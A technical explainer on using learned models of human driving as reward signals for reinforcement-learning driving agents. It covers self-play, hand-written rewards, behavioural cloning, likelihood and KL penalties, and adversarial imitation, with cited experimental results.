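# Human driving models as reward signals for reinforcement-learning driving agents

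## Why driving agents need a reward for human-likeness

A self-driving agent that learns only to arrive safely can become a competent driver with habits that no person has, and people would have to share the road with it. A human-likeness reward addresses this problem by giving the agent more reward when it moves the way human drivers do. To build one, engineers first fit a probabilistic model of what drivers do next to recorded traffic. They then freeze this *human model* and train a separate agent in simulation, rewarding it both for arriving safely and for motion that is probable under the human model.

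### Reinforcement learning in traffic

Reinforcement learning is trial and error with numerical feedback. At each time step the agent receives an observation (its speed, nearby vehicles, the road edge), chooses an action such as a steering angle and an acceleration, and receives a number, the reward. The *policy* is its rule for choosing, written π(a | o): a probability distribution over actions a given the observation o, which in practice a neural network computes. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected *return*, the sum

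r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

of the rewards in an episode. The discount factor γ is a number slightly below 1, so a reward counts for less the later it comes.

Most of the driving work in this field uses Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). The current policy drives until a buffer of experience is full. A second network, the critic, estimates the expected return from each situation. An action's *advantage* is the return that actually followed it minus the critic's estimate. PPO raises the probability of actions with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of the rest. To limit each update, it gives no further gain for moving an action's probability beyond a set fraction, often 20%. The updated policy then fills a new buffer.

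A driving simulator needs a way to control the other cars. In *log replay*, they repeat their recorded paths and do not react, so a recorded car may run into the back of an agent that has braked. Researchers therefore often count *at-fault* collisions, those the agent caused, separately. In *self-play*, copies of the same policy drive every vehicle. *Scaling Curriculum Learning For Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which a simulator runs hundreds or thousands of traffic scenes in parallel and one network learns from the experience of all the vehicles. The traffic improves as the policy does, which *TerraZero* (2026) describes as an automatic curriculum.

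### What a minimal reward leaves open

Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, used close to the simplest task reward that works: +1 for reaching the goal, −1 for a collision or for leaving the road, and 0 otherwise. Ignoring discounting, any car that reaches the goal without colliding or leaving the road earns +1. A car that drives on the wrong side, passes within inches of other vehicles and never gives way therefore earns as much as one that keeps to its own side, leaves a two-second gap and gives way at the junction. Cornelisse and colleagues point out that an agent could even arrive in reverse.

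Self-play does not close these gaps, because any convention works when every driver shares it, as they do in self-play. Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024), in *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, observed that nothing in such training favours the left side of the road over the right, and that copies of one policy can drive much closer together than human reaction times allow. On unseen scenes, their plain self-play agents collided 8.9% of the time among copies of themselves and 27.3% of the time among replayed human drivers. Some of the collisions with replayed cars were unavoidable, since those cars do not react, and the agents had trained for only 140 million steps. With 20 billion steps, in a different simulator, Cornelisse and colleagues measured 1.0% and 2.7% respectively. More training therefore reduces the problem considerably,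 though 2.1% of the replay runs still ended in an at-fault collision.

The objective does influence speed, but it rewards arriving as early as possible, whereas people usually want to arrive in reasonable time without minimising it. A goal worth 1 that the agent reaches after T steps contributes γ^T to the return, so the agent gains from every step it can save without crashing. The self-play agents of Cornelisse and colleagues took 38 steps per episode on average, while otherwise identical agents with a human model in their training took 64. With γ = 0.99, for example, arriving after 38 steps is worth 0.68 and arriving after 64 is worth 0.53. The position errors also reflect this difference in speed. Compared with the recorded human, the plain self-play car was off by 13.3 metres along the direction of travel but only 2.4 metres sideways, so it took roughly the human's route at a very different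 pace.

### Writing the missing rules by hand

The obvious response is to add terms to the reward. Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, did this at the largest scale so far reported, 1.6 billion simulated kilometres, in a simulator called GIGAFLOW. Their reward adds up nine terms: reaching goals, collisions, leaving the road, harsh acceleration, lane-keeping, forward speed, reversing, crossing a stop line at a red light, and a small penalty for each time step. They drew most of the coefficients at random for each agent in each episode, with the collision penalty, for example, ranging from 0 to 3. Each agent receives its own coefficients as an input, so one network learns a range of styles from timid to reckless, and engineers can choose a style after training by setting the coefficients. For more variety, they made up to 5% of agents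 intermittently blind to other vehicles and had up to 10% brake without cause.

The resulting policy, with cautious settings, averaged more than 3 million simulated kilometres between incidents and beat the previous best on three driving benchmarks without human data. This is the best evidence against needing a human model. *CounterPlay* (2026) still starts from a policy trained in the same reward-conditioned way.

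Cusumano-Towner and colleagues call their reward minimalistic, while Cornelisse and colleagues count nine individually tuned terms and call the approach labour-intensive and brittle. Each term is simple, but somebody had to get each one right, and the terms interact with discounting in ways that are easy to miss. For example, GIGAFLOW's discount factor is 0.999 and a training step lasts 0.3 seconds, so an agent that waits a minute at a red light gives up about 18% of the value of a goal just past it. If the penalty for running the light is smaller than that loss, the agent does better by driving through. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues call this the "impatient nature" of discounted reward, and they capped red lights in training at ten seconds, which cuts the loss to about 3%.

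Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), at the University of Tartu, have since shown what can go wrong with a similar method. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, they trained policies by self-play on a detailed map of their city, using a GIGAFLOW-style reward, random coefficients and no human data, and then checked the driving against traffic rules.

- At red lights, the penalty applied to crossing the stop line, and the line spanned only the lane entering the junction. In 16% of the 110 violations they inspected, the car swung into the oncoming lane and went round the line. (Most of the other violations came from a difference in how the test simulator counts them.)
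- Where a side road with a stop line met a main road, no cars collided in 63 constructed encounters, but the car on the *main* road gave way in 59% of them. Hiding the stop lines from the policy changed the outcome in a single encounter.
- At crosswalks, the car stopped for a waiting pedestrian in 39% of 64 scenes. When the pedestrian was already walking, it cut across in front in 15%.
- Before left turns, the car moved into the correct lane only one to three seconds ahead of the turn, though for right turns it usually moved over early.

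The stop-line result is the most informative because the cars had learned to negotiate successfully by some rule of their own, unrelated to the markings.

Not all of this counts against hand-written rewards in general. The Tartu networks were a tenth the size of GIGAFLOW's and scored lower on the shared benchmarks, and GIGAFLOW's policy committed very few red-light violations under a penalty that Sisask and colleagues believe was nearly the same. Sisask and colleagues had also deliberately left out a penalty for crossing stop lines, because most such lines in Tartu mean "give way". A better penalty would close the oncoming-lane loophole. Yielding is harder to reward, because a reward term would need a general algorithm for deciding whether a vehicle yielded, and the group reports that it has not found one. It suggests learning such behaviour from human data.

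### Why copying people is not enough

The direct way to teach an agent human driving habits is *behavioural cloning*, supervised learning that predicts the recorded human action from the observation. But when the trained agent drives, its errors can compound. Suppose a small error puts the car 20 centimetres too close to the kerb. Recorded drivers were seldom there, so the data holds few examples of how to get back. The next prediction is a little worse, and the car drifts further from anything in the recordings. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (Rowe, Girgis and colleagues, 2026) attributes these compounding errors to the narrow range of states in driving logs and to the lack of *closed-loop* practice, in which the agent's own actions determine the states it meets next. The paper argues that collecting more data does not by itself remove the weakness.

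The clone that Cornelisse and Vinitsky trained matched 97–99% of the human actions when the log supplied every observation. It reached the goal 73% of the time when it drove the same vehicles that had supplied its data. Replaying the humans' actions, rounded to the simulator's grid, reached it only 78% of the time, so much of the clone's shortfall came from the data and the grid. When the clone drove other vehicles, chosen at random, the goal rate fell to 51% and it left the road 16% of the time. Scale helps only in part. A much larger imitation model, trained on 52 days of driving and then fine-tuned in closed loop, still collided 6.1% of the time in the 2026 tests when it drove every vehicle, compared with 1.0% for self-play with no human data.

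A classical remedy is to ask an expert what to do in the states that the learner reaches. Engineers can't ask the drivers in a recording, but they can query a model of human driving at every step and in any state. This is the main attraction of turning recorded driving into a reward, although the model's output may be unreliable in states far from the data.

### The combined objective

The agent then maximises the expected return of a two-part reward,

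r = r_task + w · h,

where r_task is the task reward, h measures how human-like the motion is under the human model, and w is the *human-likeness weight*. Some methods instead leave the reward alone and subtract a penalty from the training objective, with a weight that plays the same role.

A few terms recur in every version of h. The *log-probability* of an action is the logarithm of the probability that the human model gives it. It is 0 for a certainty, about −0.7 for an even chance, and about −4.6 for a chance of one in a hundred. For continuous quantities such as a position in metres, the model gives a *density*, which is probability per unit of length or area and can exceed 1. The *score* is the gradient of the log-density with respect to the motion, and it points in the direction that increases human-likeness fastest for a small change in motion. The *covariance* is a matrix that describes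 the predicted spread of motion around the model's prediction in each direction. For a car on a straight road, that spread might be metres along the lane and centimetres across it. The *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* compares two distributions p and q over actions by the sum Σ p(a) log(p(a)/q(a)), which is zero when they are identical and grows as they differ more.

The weight matters because these quantities add up quickly. If an agent acts five times a second and each action it picks has probability one half, its total log-probability over an eight-second scene is about −28, compared with a goal reward of 1.

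*TerraZero* objects that a penalty for departing from human behaviour ties the agent to the logged demonstrations and stops self-play from exploring beyond them. A large penalty weight would do this, but a small one constrains the agent less than the objection suggests. Replaying the human actions in Cornelisse and Vinitsky's dataset took cars off the road more than 12% of the time because the data was noisy, but the agents they trained with a penalty for departing from a policy cloned from those actions went off the road only 2–4% of the time.

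Many of the human-likeness figures in this field come from the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge (WOSAC). Its realism score runs from 0 to 1 and measures how probable recorded human motion is under the range of motions that the simulated agents produce. *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* (2023) defines realism as matching the full distribution of human behaviour. Small differences in the score matter. In the 2026 tests, self-play without human data scored 0.680 and the large imitation model scored 0.755.

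### A short history

Rewarding driving agents for human-likeness predates the current simulators. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Human-Like Driving Policies in Collision Avoidance Tasks* (Emuna, Borowsky and Biess, 2020) rewarded an agent for reproducing the mean and variance of one person's speed and road position on a track with fixed obstacles. The idea of using a learned model's likelihood instead of matching statistics came from outside driving. *Video Prediction Models as Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* (Escontrela and colleagues, 2023) used the log-likelihoods of a pretrained video model as the reward. Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024) then trained driving agents through self-play with a KL penalty for diverging from a behavioural-cloning model. *SPACER* (Chang, Rangesh and colleagues, 2025) replaced the small cloned model with a large traffic model that picks each short piece of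 motion from a fixed vocabulary, and used it to compute both a log-probability reward and a KL penalty.

In 2026, Cornelisse and colleagues returned to a small clone. They used 30 minutes of human driving, as in 2024, but more than a hundred times as much simulated practice. When the agent drove among replayed human drivers, its at-fault collision rate fell from 2.1% without the clone to 0.7% with it.

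## The human driving model that supplies the reward

### From recorded traffic to training data

A driving log records where each vehicle was and which way it pointed, usually ten times a second. It doesn't include steering angles or pedal positions. Engineers who want to model human actions therefore first have to work out which action in their simulator would have produced each recorded movement.

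Cornelisse and colleagues keep this step simple by using actions that are themselves small movements. An action is a triple (Δx, Δy, Δψ): how far the car moves forward, how far it moves sideways and how much it turns in a tenth of a second. If the car goes from position (xₜ, yₜ) with heading ψₜ to (xₜ₊₁, yₜ₊₁) with heading ψₜ₊₁, rotating the displacement into the car's own frame gives the action:

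Δx = cos ψₜ · (xₜ₊₁ − xₜ) + sin ψₜ · (yₜ₊₁ − yₜ)

Δy = −sin ψₜ · (xₜ₊₁ − xₜ) + cos ψₜ · (yₜ₊₁ − yₜ)

Δψ = ψₜ₊₁ − ψₜ

A car that points due north and moves 1.2 metres north and 2 centimetres west has Δx = 1.2 m and Δy = 0.02 m. It is travelling at about 43 km/h and drifting slightly left.

The next step clips each component to a plausible range (up to 3.5 metres forward per step, or 126 km/h) and rounds it to the nearest of a fixed list of values, so that the human model can later give every value a probability. With 512 values per component, cars that replayed the rounded actions ended up 9.7 centimetres from the recorded path on average, compared with 0.1 centimetres for unrounded actions. Almost all of the error was sideways. The cars left the road in 1.2% of runs, compared with 0.8% without rounding, but they completed the route every time, which suggests that much of the noise in Cornelisse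 and Vinitsky's 2024 data was avoidable.

The model also needs the observation that went with each action. The group replays the log in the simulator and stores what an agent in the car's position would have observed. At each step they move the car directly to its next recorded position, because rounding errors would add up if it followed the rounded actions.

The human driving model uses only the path of the Waymo car that made the recording, which had an expert human driver at the wheel. The other vehicles' paths come from that car's sensors and are noisier, and nobody knows how well those people drove. Each nine-second scene therefore yields nine seconds of data, and 200 scenes make up the 30 minutes in the paper's headline result. The model represents an expert driver in a test vehicle, who may not drive like people in ordinary traffic.

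Training is maximum likelihood. The network τ with parameters φ minimises

Σ −log τ_φ(a | o)

over all recorded pairs of observation o and action a. Each of the three action components has its own output, and the log-probability of an action is the sum of the three. This treats the components as independent once the observation is fixed. Suppose half of drivers brake and hold their line while the other half keep their speed and swerve. The model would then give a quarter of its probability to braking *while* swerving, which none of them did. Training stops when the error on held-out scenes stops falling, and the group then freezes the network. From that point the same observation and action always produce the same log-probability, however the agent changes.

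### Four kinds of model

The small clone just described needs the least compute of the options. It outputs only a list of probabilities, so scoring an action takes one pass through a small network. Training an agent with it takes 15 hours in total on one consumer graphics card.

A *tokenised model* works much like a language model, with short pieces of motion in place of words. At each step, it uses the map and everyone's past motion to compute, for every vehicle in the scene, the probability of each piece in its vocabulary. *SMART* (2024) introduced the design that Chang and colleagues use. They clustered recorded motion into 200 pieces of 0.2 seconds each, then applied CAT-K, a fine-tuning method in which the model drives in simulation and learns to stay close to the recorded traffic. In their tests, this fine-tuning raised the model's realism score from 0.720 to 0.766. Model size seems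 to matter less, as *SMART* reports 0.759 with 7 million parameters and 0.761 with 101 million.

Generating traffic with SMART takes 5 to 20 milliseconds per step. Scoring takes less computation, because the agents have already chosen their actions and a single pass can score a whole batch of driving. Chang and colleagues still had to halve the number of parallel scenes because of memory limits, which roughly doubled training time. Preparing the model also took 16 data-centre GPUs and about 500,000 scenes.

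A *Gaussian predictor* outputs a mean and a covariance for the vehicle's next position or its next control inputs. A single Gaussian has only one peak, so when some drivers pass an obstacle on the left and others on the right, the best-fitting peak may lie on the obstacle. A *Gaussian mixture* gives each option its own peak and probability. *Conditional Predictive Behavior Planning with Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Human-like Autonomous Driving* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2022) predicts several joint futures for the surrounding traffic in this way, with a mean and covariance at each time step. The paper uses these predictions for planning, but the same kind of output could serve as a reward because its log-density has a short formula.

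A *diffusion model* starts from random noise and removes it over many steps until a plausible trajectory remains. It produces good samples but doesn't directly output the probability of a trajectory it didn't generate. Chang and colleagues preferred a tokenised model because its likelihoods are tractable. A diffusion model does estimate the score, which allows a different kind of reward.

| Model | Output | Likelihood of a given motion | Cost of scoring |
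|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural clone | Probability of each value of each action component | Exact | One pass, small network |
| Tokenised model | Probability of each piece of motion, for every vehicle | Exact | One pass per batch, larger network |
| Gaussian mixture | Means, covariances and probabilities of several futures | Exact density | One pass |
| Diffusion model | Sampled trajectories | Not directly available | Many passes |

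"Exact" here means only that the computer can calculate the model's own probability without approximation. That probability may still be a poor estimate of what people do.

### A shared set of actions and an unequal view

Chang and colleagues give the policy the same vocabulary as the human model, a set of 200 pieces of motion. Both networks output 200 numbers in the same order, so the KL penalty is a sum of 200 terms. If the policy instead chose steering angles and accelerations, the simulator would have to carry out each action, find the nearest piece and look up its probability to score the action, at every step and for every vehicle. Different steering commands would often match the same piece and earn the same reward. A KL penalty would be even harder to compute, because it sums over actions and needs both probabilities for each one.

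However, the agent must use the model's set of movements and its timing. Chang and colleagues' agents make five decisions a second, although the simulator runs at ten steps a second, and they can perform only the 200 recorded kinds of movement. Cornelisse and colleagues' finer grid instead includes movements that no car can make, such as sliding sideways. They deal with these by capping acceleration at 8 m/s² and limiting sideways motion to what steering allows.

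The human driving model and the agent can receive different inputs. In Cornelisse and colleagues' method, the clone receives the same observation as the agent. Chang and colleagues' tokenised model receives the whole scene and its history, while the agent receives only its surroundings within 50 metres and no history. Chang and colleagues compare the model to a teacher with privileged information. The agent needs the model only during training, so the finished policy can drive without that information.

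A wider view improves the human model's predictions, but the agent can't always act on them. Suppose that half the time a queue stands just beyond the agent's 50-metre view. The model gives braking a probability of 0.9 when there is a queue and 0.1 when there isn't. The average log-probability of braking is then ½ log 0.9 + ½ log 0.1 ≈ −1.2, and the average for not braking is the same. The agent therefore learns nothing about whether to brake, even though the model's prediction strongly favours one action in each case.

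The clone's observation includes the destination, but the tokenised model predicts only from the map and past motion. If one driver in ten turns right at a junction, a model without this input gives the turn a log-probability of about −2.3, even when the agent has been instructed to turn right.

### How good the model has to be

Cornelisse and colleagues trained clones on four amounts of human driving data and tested each on held-out scenes. In the table, accuracy is the share of recorded action components that the clone predicted exactly, and the loss is the average of −log τ, so lower is better. The self-play score is the share of runs in which a vehicle reached its goal without colliding or leaving the road, with the clone driving every vehicle.

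| Human driving | Accuracy | Within five values | Loss | Self-play score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 23.4% | 72.4% | 15.7 | 0.215 |
| 30 minutes | 36.1% | 87.3% | 5.3 | 0.277 |
| 3 hours | 48.2% | 92.6% | 1.6 | 0.502 |
| 30 hours | 52.8% | 94.9% | 1.3 | 0.685 |

These clones are bad drivers. The one trained on 30 minutes of data fails nearly three times out of four, but using it for the reward brought the agents' at-fault collision rate down to 0.7%. The clones trained on 3 hours and 30 hours of data did about equally well, at 0.6% and 0.8%. Only the 10-minute clone was clearly worse, at 1.4%.

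Realism likewise reached 0.725 with 30 minutes of data and didn't improve with more. Cornelisse and colleagues suggest that the quality of the clone limits realism, but this seems inconsistent with their own table, in which the clones kept improving well beyond 30 minutes. The limit may come from something all the clones share, such as the independent action components or the fixed penalty weight, but the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

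Chang and colleagues ran a similar test with tokenised models of 0.3, 1 and 3 million parameters, each with and without CAT-K fine-tuning. The weakest of the six had a realism score of 0.636, but agents trained with it still reached 0.732. Agents also scored about 0.73 when the vocabulary was changed to 100 or 400 pieces. Self-play without any human model scored 0.710 and the full method scored 0.741, so training with the weakest model achieved about seven-tenths of the full method's improvement over self-play alone.

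This result is odd because the weakest model drives less realistically than agents trained without a human model. The likely explanation is that a model's errors compound when it drives, whereas a model used for scoring only has to rate the next fraction of a second, in situations that a more competent driver has reached. The 30-minute clone can do that fairly well, since 87% of its predictions fall within five values of the human action.

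High accuracy doesn't guarantee a useful reward. As a baseline, Chang and colleagues trained a clone on the full Waymo dataset to 92% validation accuracy, but a KL penalty based on it raised realism only from 0.710 to 0.716. Cornelisse and colleagues used 30 minutes of data and raised realism from 0.680 to 0.725. The accuracies aren't comparable because the action sets differ. The two groups also used different penalty weights (0.01 and 0.075) and amounts of self-play (1 billion and 20 billion steps). Any of these differences might explain the gap.

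Related evidence comes from models that play the other drivers instead of supplying the reward. In *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility*, Jiang, Kulic and colleagues (2026) built eight models of motorway drivers and trained a separate agent in traffic controlled by each. They then tested every agent in all eight kinds of traffic and checked whether standard measures of similarity to human data could identify the model that had trained the best agent. None did so reliably. One of these measures, the Fréchet distance, compares the overall distributions of real and simulated trajectories. With one representation of the data, the model it ranked first was always 85% of the way from best to worst. With another, the model it ranked first varied from the best to one 85% of the way down.

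The three neural networks crashed in 45–63% of runs, while the rule-based models almost never crashed. Yet agents trained among the neural networks coped better with unfamiliar traffic. Jiang and colleagues suspect that training in difficult traffic helps agents, but only up to a point. Models that moved at random crashed in over 90% of runs, and agents trained among them performed poorly.

This applies only partly to rewards. It supports the general point that a model's realism as a driver is a weak guide to its value in training. But a reckless model can teach an agent to be careful when it controls the other cars, while using it as the reward encourages the agent to drive recklessly too. For example, a model that gives high probability to tailgating will encourage tailgating, however useful it might be as traffic.

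### States that no human visited

Self-play begins with random driving, so cars initially veer off the road and point the wrong way. The human model then has to rate actions in situations that its data doesn't contain. It still outputs a full set of probabilities, without any indication that they aren't based on similar situations in the data.

Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, showed that a model of expert behaviour can be most confident where it has the least data. They fitted Gaussian models to expert demonstrations of simulated walking robots and robot hands by maximum likelihood, the usual method. Away from the demonstrations, the models' predicted variance collapsed towards zero when it should have increased.

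The effect on training follows from the formula for the score of a Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ:

∇ₐ log p(a) = −(a − μ)/σ²

If an agent's acceleration differs from the model's mean by 1 m/s², the gradient has size 4 when σ = 0.5 and size 400 when σ = 0.05. The larger gradient pushes the agent hard towards an action that is little more than a guess. In the robot tasks this made learning slow and unstable. Setting a minimum for σ keeps the gradient from growing too large but, as Rudner and colleagues point out, still pulls the agent towards a bad mean. They instead used a Gaussian process, a type of model whose uncertainty grows with distance from the data.

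None of the driving papers discussed here uses that remedy, though a milder form of the problem appears in one. When Chang and colleagues used a clone with ordinary control actions, they had to put a floor of 10⁻²⁰ under its probabilities (a log-probability of about −46) to keep the gradients stable. Their tokenised model didn't need the floor, and they argue that it gives useful guidance in self-play states outside the recordings. The agents' realism scores are consistent with this, but they are averaged over whole scenes and don't test the model's probabilities in unusual states.

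Unfamiliar places seem to be less of a problem than unfamiliar behaviour. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) trained agents on maps of Singapore without any human driving data from that city. Agents trained from scratch by self-play reached their goals 99% of the time and scored 0.65–0.70 for realism. Agents that started from a pretrained model of human driving, and were penalised for deviating from it, scored about 0.76. Some of that gain may come from the pretrained starting point rather than the penalty.

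Another option is to keep the agent out of states where the reward means little. *DriveMLP* (2026) rewards an agent for staying close to a recorded human's position and speed, which amounts to a likelihood reward with Gaussian noise around the recorded path. It ends the episode when the agent strays too far, on the grounds that the comparison is no longer meaningful. The agent therefore practices correcting small errors but not recovering from large ones.

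### Rewards fitted to demonstrations

A frozen human model is only one way to get a reward out of recorded driving. *Inverse reinforcement learning* starts from the assumption that drivers are already maximising some reward, and tries to recover it. In the maximum-entropy version that Huang, Wu and Lv (2020), in *Driving Behavior Modeling using Naturalistic Human Driving Data with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, applied to motorway driving, the probability of a trajectory ζ is

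P(ζ) = exp(θ · f(ζ)) / Z

where f(ζ) lists features of the trajectory, θ holds their weights, and Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. Training adjusts θ until the model's average features match those of the human trajectories.

Taking logarithms gives log P(ζ) = θ · f(ζ) − log Z. Z is the same for every trajectory from a given starting situation, so the recovered reward, θ · f(ζ), and the log-likelihood rank those trajectories identically. The model differs in form from the one behind a likelihood reward because its reward is defined by a short list of weights that a person can read. Huang, Wu and Lv fitted a separate list for each driver to capture individual preferences.

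Z is hard to compute because it sums over every possible trajectory. Earlier methods had to solve a new reinforcement learning problem each time the weights changed. Huang, Wu and Lv replace the sum with a limited set of generated candidate trajectories, and the 2022 planner by Huang and colleagues uses 10 to 30 of them. This takes little computation and is stable, but somebody still has to choose the features, and an agent trained on the result could misbehave in any way the features don't measure.

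*Adversarial imitation* uses no hand-picked features. A second network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish human driving from the agent's, and the agent earns more reward when the discriminator rates its driving as more likely to be human. *Imitating Driver Behavior with Generative Adversarial Networks* (Kuefler, Morton and colleagues, 2017) applied the method to motorway driving. Its reward was −log(1 − D), where D is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that an action came from a human. This reward is about 0.7 when D is 0.5 and 4.6 when D is 0.99.

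The agents trained by Kuefler and colleagues stayed on the road over ten-second runs where behavioural clones drifted off, although the clones were more accurate over the first two seconds or so. The agents also learned to alternate between slight left and right turns on straight roads, and the reward did not remove this habit. The researchers suggested adding a hand-written penalty for it.

The main practical trouble with this approach is that the reward keeps moving. Konstantinidis, Sackmann and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Efficient and Robust Behavior Models for Multi-Agent Driving Simulation*, describe a particularly awkward case. Their reward is log D − log(1 − D), which is negative whenever the discriminator thinks the driving is probably artificial. A good discriminator is usually right, so the agent loses reward at almost every step. Crashing ends the episode and stops the losses.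 Better discriminators thus gave agents *less* reason to avoid a crash. (Log-probabilities have the same defect, since they are never above zero.)

An earlier version of the method added a constant 5 to every reward. Konstantinidis and colleagues instead recalculate the constant in each round of training so that the average reward stays at a chosen target. With the same network, this cut the collision rate from 1.09% to 0.67% on one dataset and from 1.38% to 0.70% on another. On the second dataset, however, the average error in final position rose from 8.5 to 9.1 metres. The target needs tuning because too high a value makes agents prioritise survival over realism. They settled on 9 for one dataset and 33 for the other.

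These agents drove far better than a behavioural clone, which collided in about 14% of runs, but their adversarial model took 44–50 hours to train on a data-centre GPU, against 1–3 hours for the clone. A frozen human model also needs reinforcement learning to produce an agent, so the 44–50 hours should be compared with the clone's training time plus the agent's. The frozen model saves time because engineers fit it once and can reuse it for every later agent, whereas a discriminator has to train alongside each new one.

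The frozen model's weakness is that it doesn't adapt to what the agent does. If it gives high probability to some odd manoeuvre, the agent can find that error and collect the reward for as long as training lasts. A discriminator would, at least in principle, learn to classify the manoeuvre as artificial and stop rewarding it, though the steering wobble in 2017 shows that this correction can fail. No experiment described here compares the two kinds of reward on the same task. In practice, agents with frozen models have also been restrained by a task reward that penalises collisions and by a human-likeness weight low enough that the reward from exploiting the model's mistakes seldom outweighs the penalty for a crash.

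## Rewarding actions by their log-likelihood

The most direct use of a frozen human model is to reward the agent at every step with the log-probability of the action it has just taken:

rₜ = rₜ(task) + α log p(aₜ | sₜ)

Here p is the human model, sₜ is the scene at step t, aₜ is the agent's action and α is the human-likeness weight. Chang and colleagues used this reward with their tokenised model, in which each agent chooses one of 200 pieces of motion, or *tokens*, five times a second. Each agent therefore makes 40 choices in an eight-second scene.

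A typical token, with a probability of 0.3, earns a reward of log 0.3 = −1.20. If the model cannot predict what a driver would do and spreads its probability evenly over 200 tokens, every token earns log(1/200) = −5.30. A rare token with a probability of 0.001 earns −6.91. Multiplying by α = 0.05, for example, changes these rewards to −0.06, −0.26 and −0.35, compared with a penalty of 0.75 for a collision. Before scaling, an untrained policy that picks tokens at random earns less than −5.30 per step on average, because tokens with very low probability pull the mean down.

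### One round of training

With Chang and colleagues' settings, a round of PPO goes as follows.

1. The policy drives up to 64 vehicles in each scene. For each vehicle it computes 200 probabilities from the local observation and samples a token, and the simulator moves the vehicle. This continues until the buffer holds 131,072 steps.
2. The human model processes the whole buffer and outputs its own 200 probabilities for every vehicle at every step. The program looks up the probability of the token that the vehicle used.
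3. The program takes the logarithm, multiplies it by α and adds the task reward.
4. The critic's estimates V turn the rewards into advantages. The program first computes δₜ = rₜ + γV(oₜ₊₁) − V(oₜ), which measures how much better the step went than the critic expected. The advantage is δₜ + γλδₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …, with γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95.
5. PPO goes through the buffer four times in batches of 8,192 steps, which makes 64 updates to the policy.

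A billion steps of training amount to about 7,600 such rounds. In each round, the human model supplies only a number, and no gradient passes through it, so the method works with any model that can score an action. Chang and colleagues point out that in scenes with many vehicles, it is often unclear which driver caused a bad outcome, and when. The log-probability helps with this by giving each vehicle separate feedback at each step.

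### The origin in video prediction

*Video Prediction Models as Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* introduced this kind of reward under the name VIPER. Its model predicts the next frame of a video instead of the next action, so it needs videos of experts but not their control inputs. Escontrela and colleagues compressed each small image into a grid of 64 or 256 codes and trained a transformer, the kind of network behind language models, to predict the codes of the next frame. The agent's reward was the log-probability of the frame that followed its action, plus a bonus for exploration.

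The agents received no task reward. On 15 tasks that involved controlling simulated bodies and on 7 Atari games, they performed nearly as well as agents trained on the task reward with full information about the simulator's state. They outperformed those agents on 6 robot-arm tasks, where the task reward arrives only after a long sequence of correct actions. The experts in the videos were trained agents and motion-planning programs, so the experiments provide little evidence about behaviour as varied as human driving.

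Some of the failures are relevant to driving. In the game Pong, the expert videos never showed the opponent scoring, so the model had not been trained on a scoreboard with opponent points, and the agent began to play erratically once the opponent scored. Masking the scoreboard made the agents more stable. In the robot arm demonstrations, consecutive frames were nearly identical, so the model gave high likelihood to staying still and the trained arms rarely moved. Escontrela and colleagues dealt with this by using only every fourth frame.

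Recorded traffic contains many stationary cars too. Suppose a car in a queue stays still with probability 0.98 at each step. Forty steps of waiting then have a total log-probability of −0.8, compared with −48 for forty typical steps of driving. At α = 0.05, waiting adds 2.4 more to the return than driving does, which is more than twice the usual reward for reaching the goal.

### Reward or loss term

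A human-likeness term can also go into the training loss. Cornelisse and colleagues add a KL penalty, which moves the policy's action probabilities towards the human model's in each situation the policy visits. The penalty doesn't account for the situations an action leads to.

A log-likelihood term in the reward takes later actions into account, because it enters the return. Suppose a car needs to turn left in a little over a second. Changing lane now has a probability of 0.2 and is followed by five typical steps, for a total log-probability of −7.6. Staying in lane now has a probability of 0.5, but the car must then cut across at the last moment, which takes two steps with a probability of 0.001 each and three typical ones, for a total of −18.1. A loss term computed from the current situation favours staying in lane, whereas a likelihood reward favours the early lane change, because it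 also rewards the agent for reaching states from which it can keep driving as people do.

*The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis* (2026) derives a related effect for language models. When the penalty for departing from a reference model is part of the reward, it affects the expected return of earlier choices. Because the penalty is summed over tokens, it also affects long stretches of text much more than the short decisions between them. The same reasoning applies to driving. If a car commits to overtaking with one token and completes the manoeuvre with thirty more, most of the likelihood reward concerns how it overtakes rather than whether it should.

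The reward accounts for later consequences, but it is a noisier training signal than a KL term in the loss. It scores one sampled action at a time and relies on the critic to estimate the consequences, while the KL term compares all 200 probabilities at once.

### The most probable action wins

Suppose that 60% of drivers pass an obstacle on the left and 40% on the right. If the agent passes on the left with probability q, its expected likelihood reward, before multiplying by α, is

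q log 0.6 + (1 − q) log 0.4 = −0.92 + 0.41q

which is greatest at q = 1. An agent that always passes on the left earns −0.51, and one that copies the human split earns −0.67. The result would be the same if people were split 51 to 49, and changing α doesn't affect it. Only the task reward can give the agent a reason to pass on the right.

A likelihood reward is called *mode-seeking* because it favors the most probable outcome, or *mode*. Escontrela and colleagues illustrate the problem with a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. The most probable sequence of 1,000 flips is all heads, which practically never happens. A drive with the most probable token at every step can be atypical for the same reason.

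Whether this matters depends on the agent's purpose. A self-driving car that always passes on the left is predictable, which may be an advantage. But simulated traffic used to test another car needs vehicles that pass on both sides.

Adding the policy's *entropy* to the objective removes the preference for the mode. Entropy, H(π) = −Σ π(a) log π(a), measures how widely the policy spreads its probability, and is zero if it always does the same thing. If the entropy has the same weight α as the likelihood reward, the expected human-likeness term at one step is

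α Σ π(a) log p(a) − α Σ π(a) log π(a) = −α Σ π(a) log(π(a)/p(a)) = −α KL(π ‖ p)

This is the reverse KL penalty. In the example, always passing on the left still scores −0.51 because its entropy is zero, but the human split now scores −0.67 + 0.67 = 0, the maximum.

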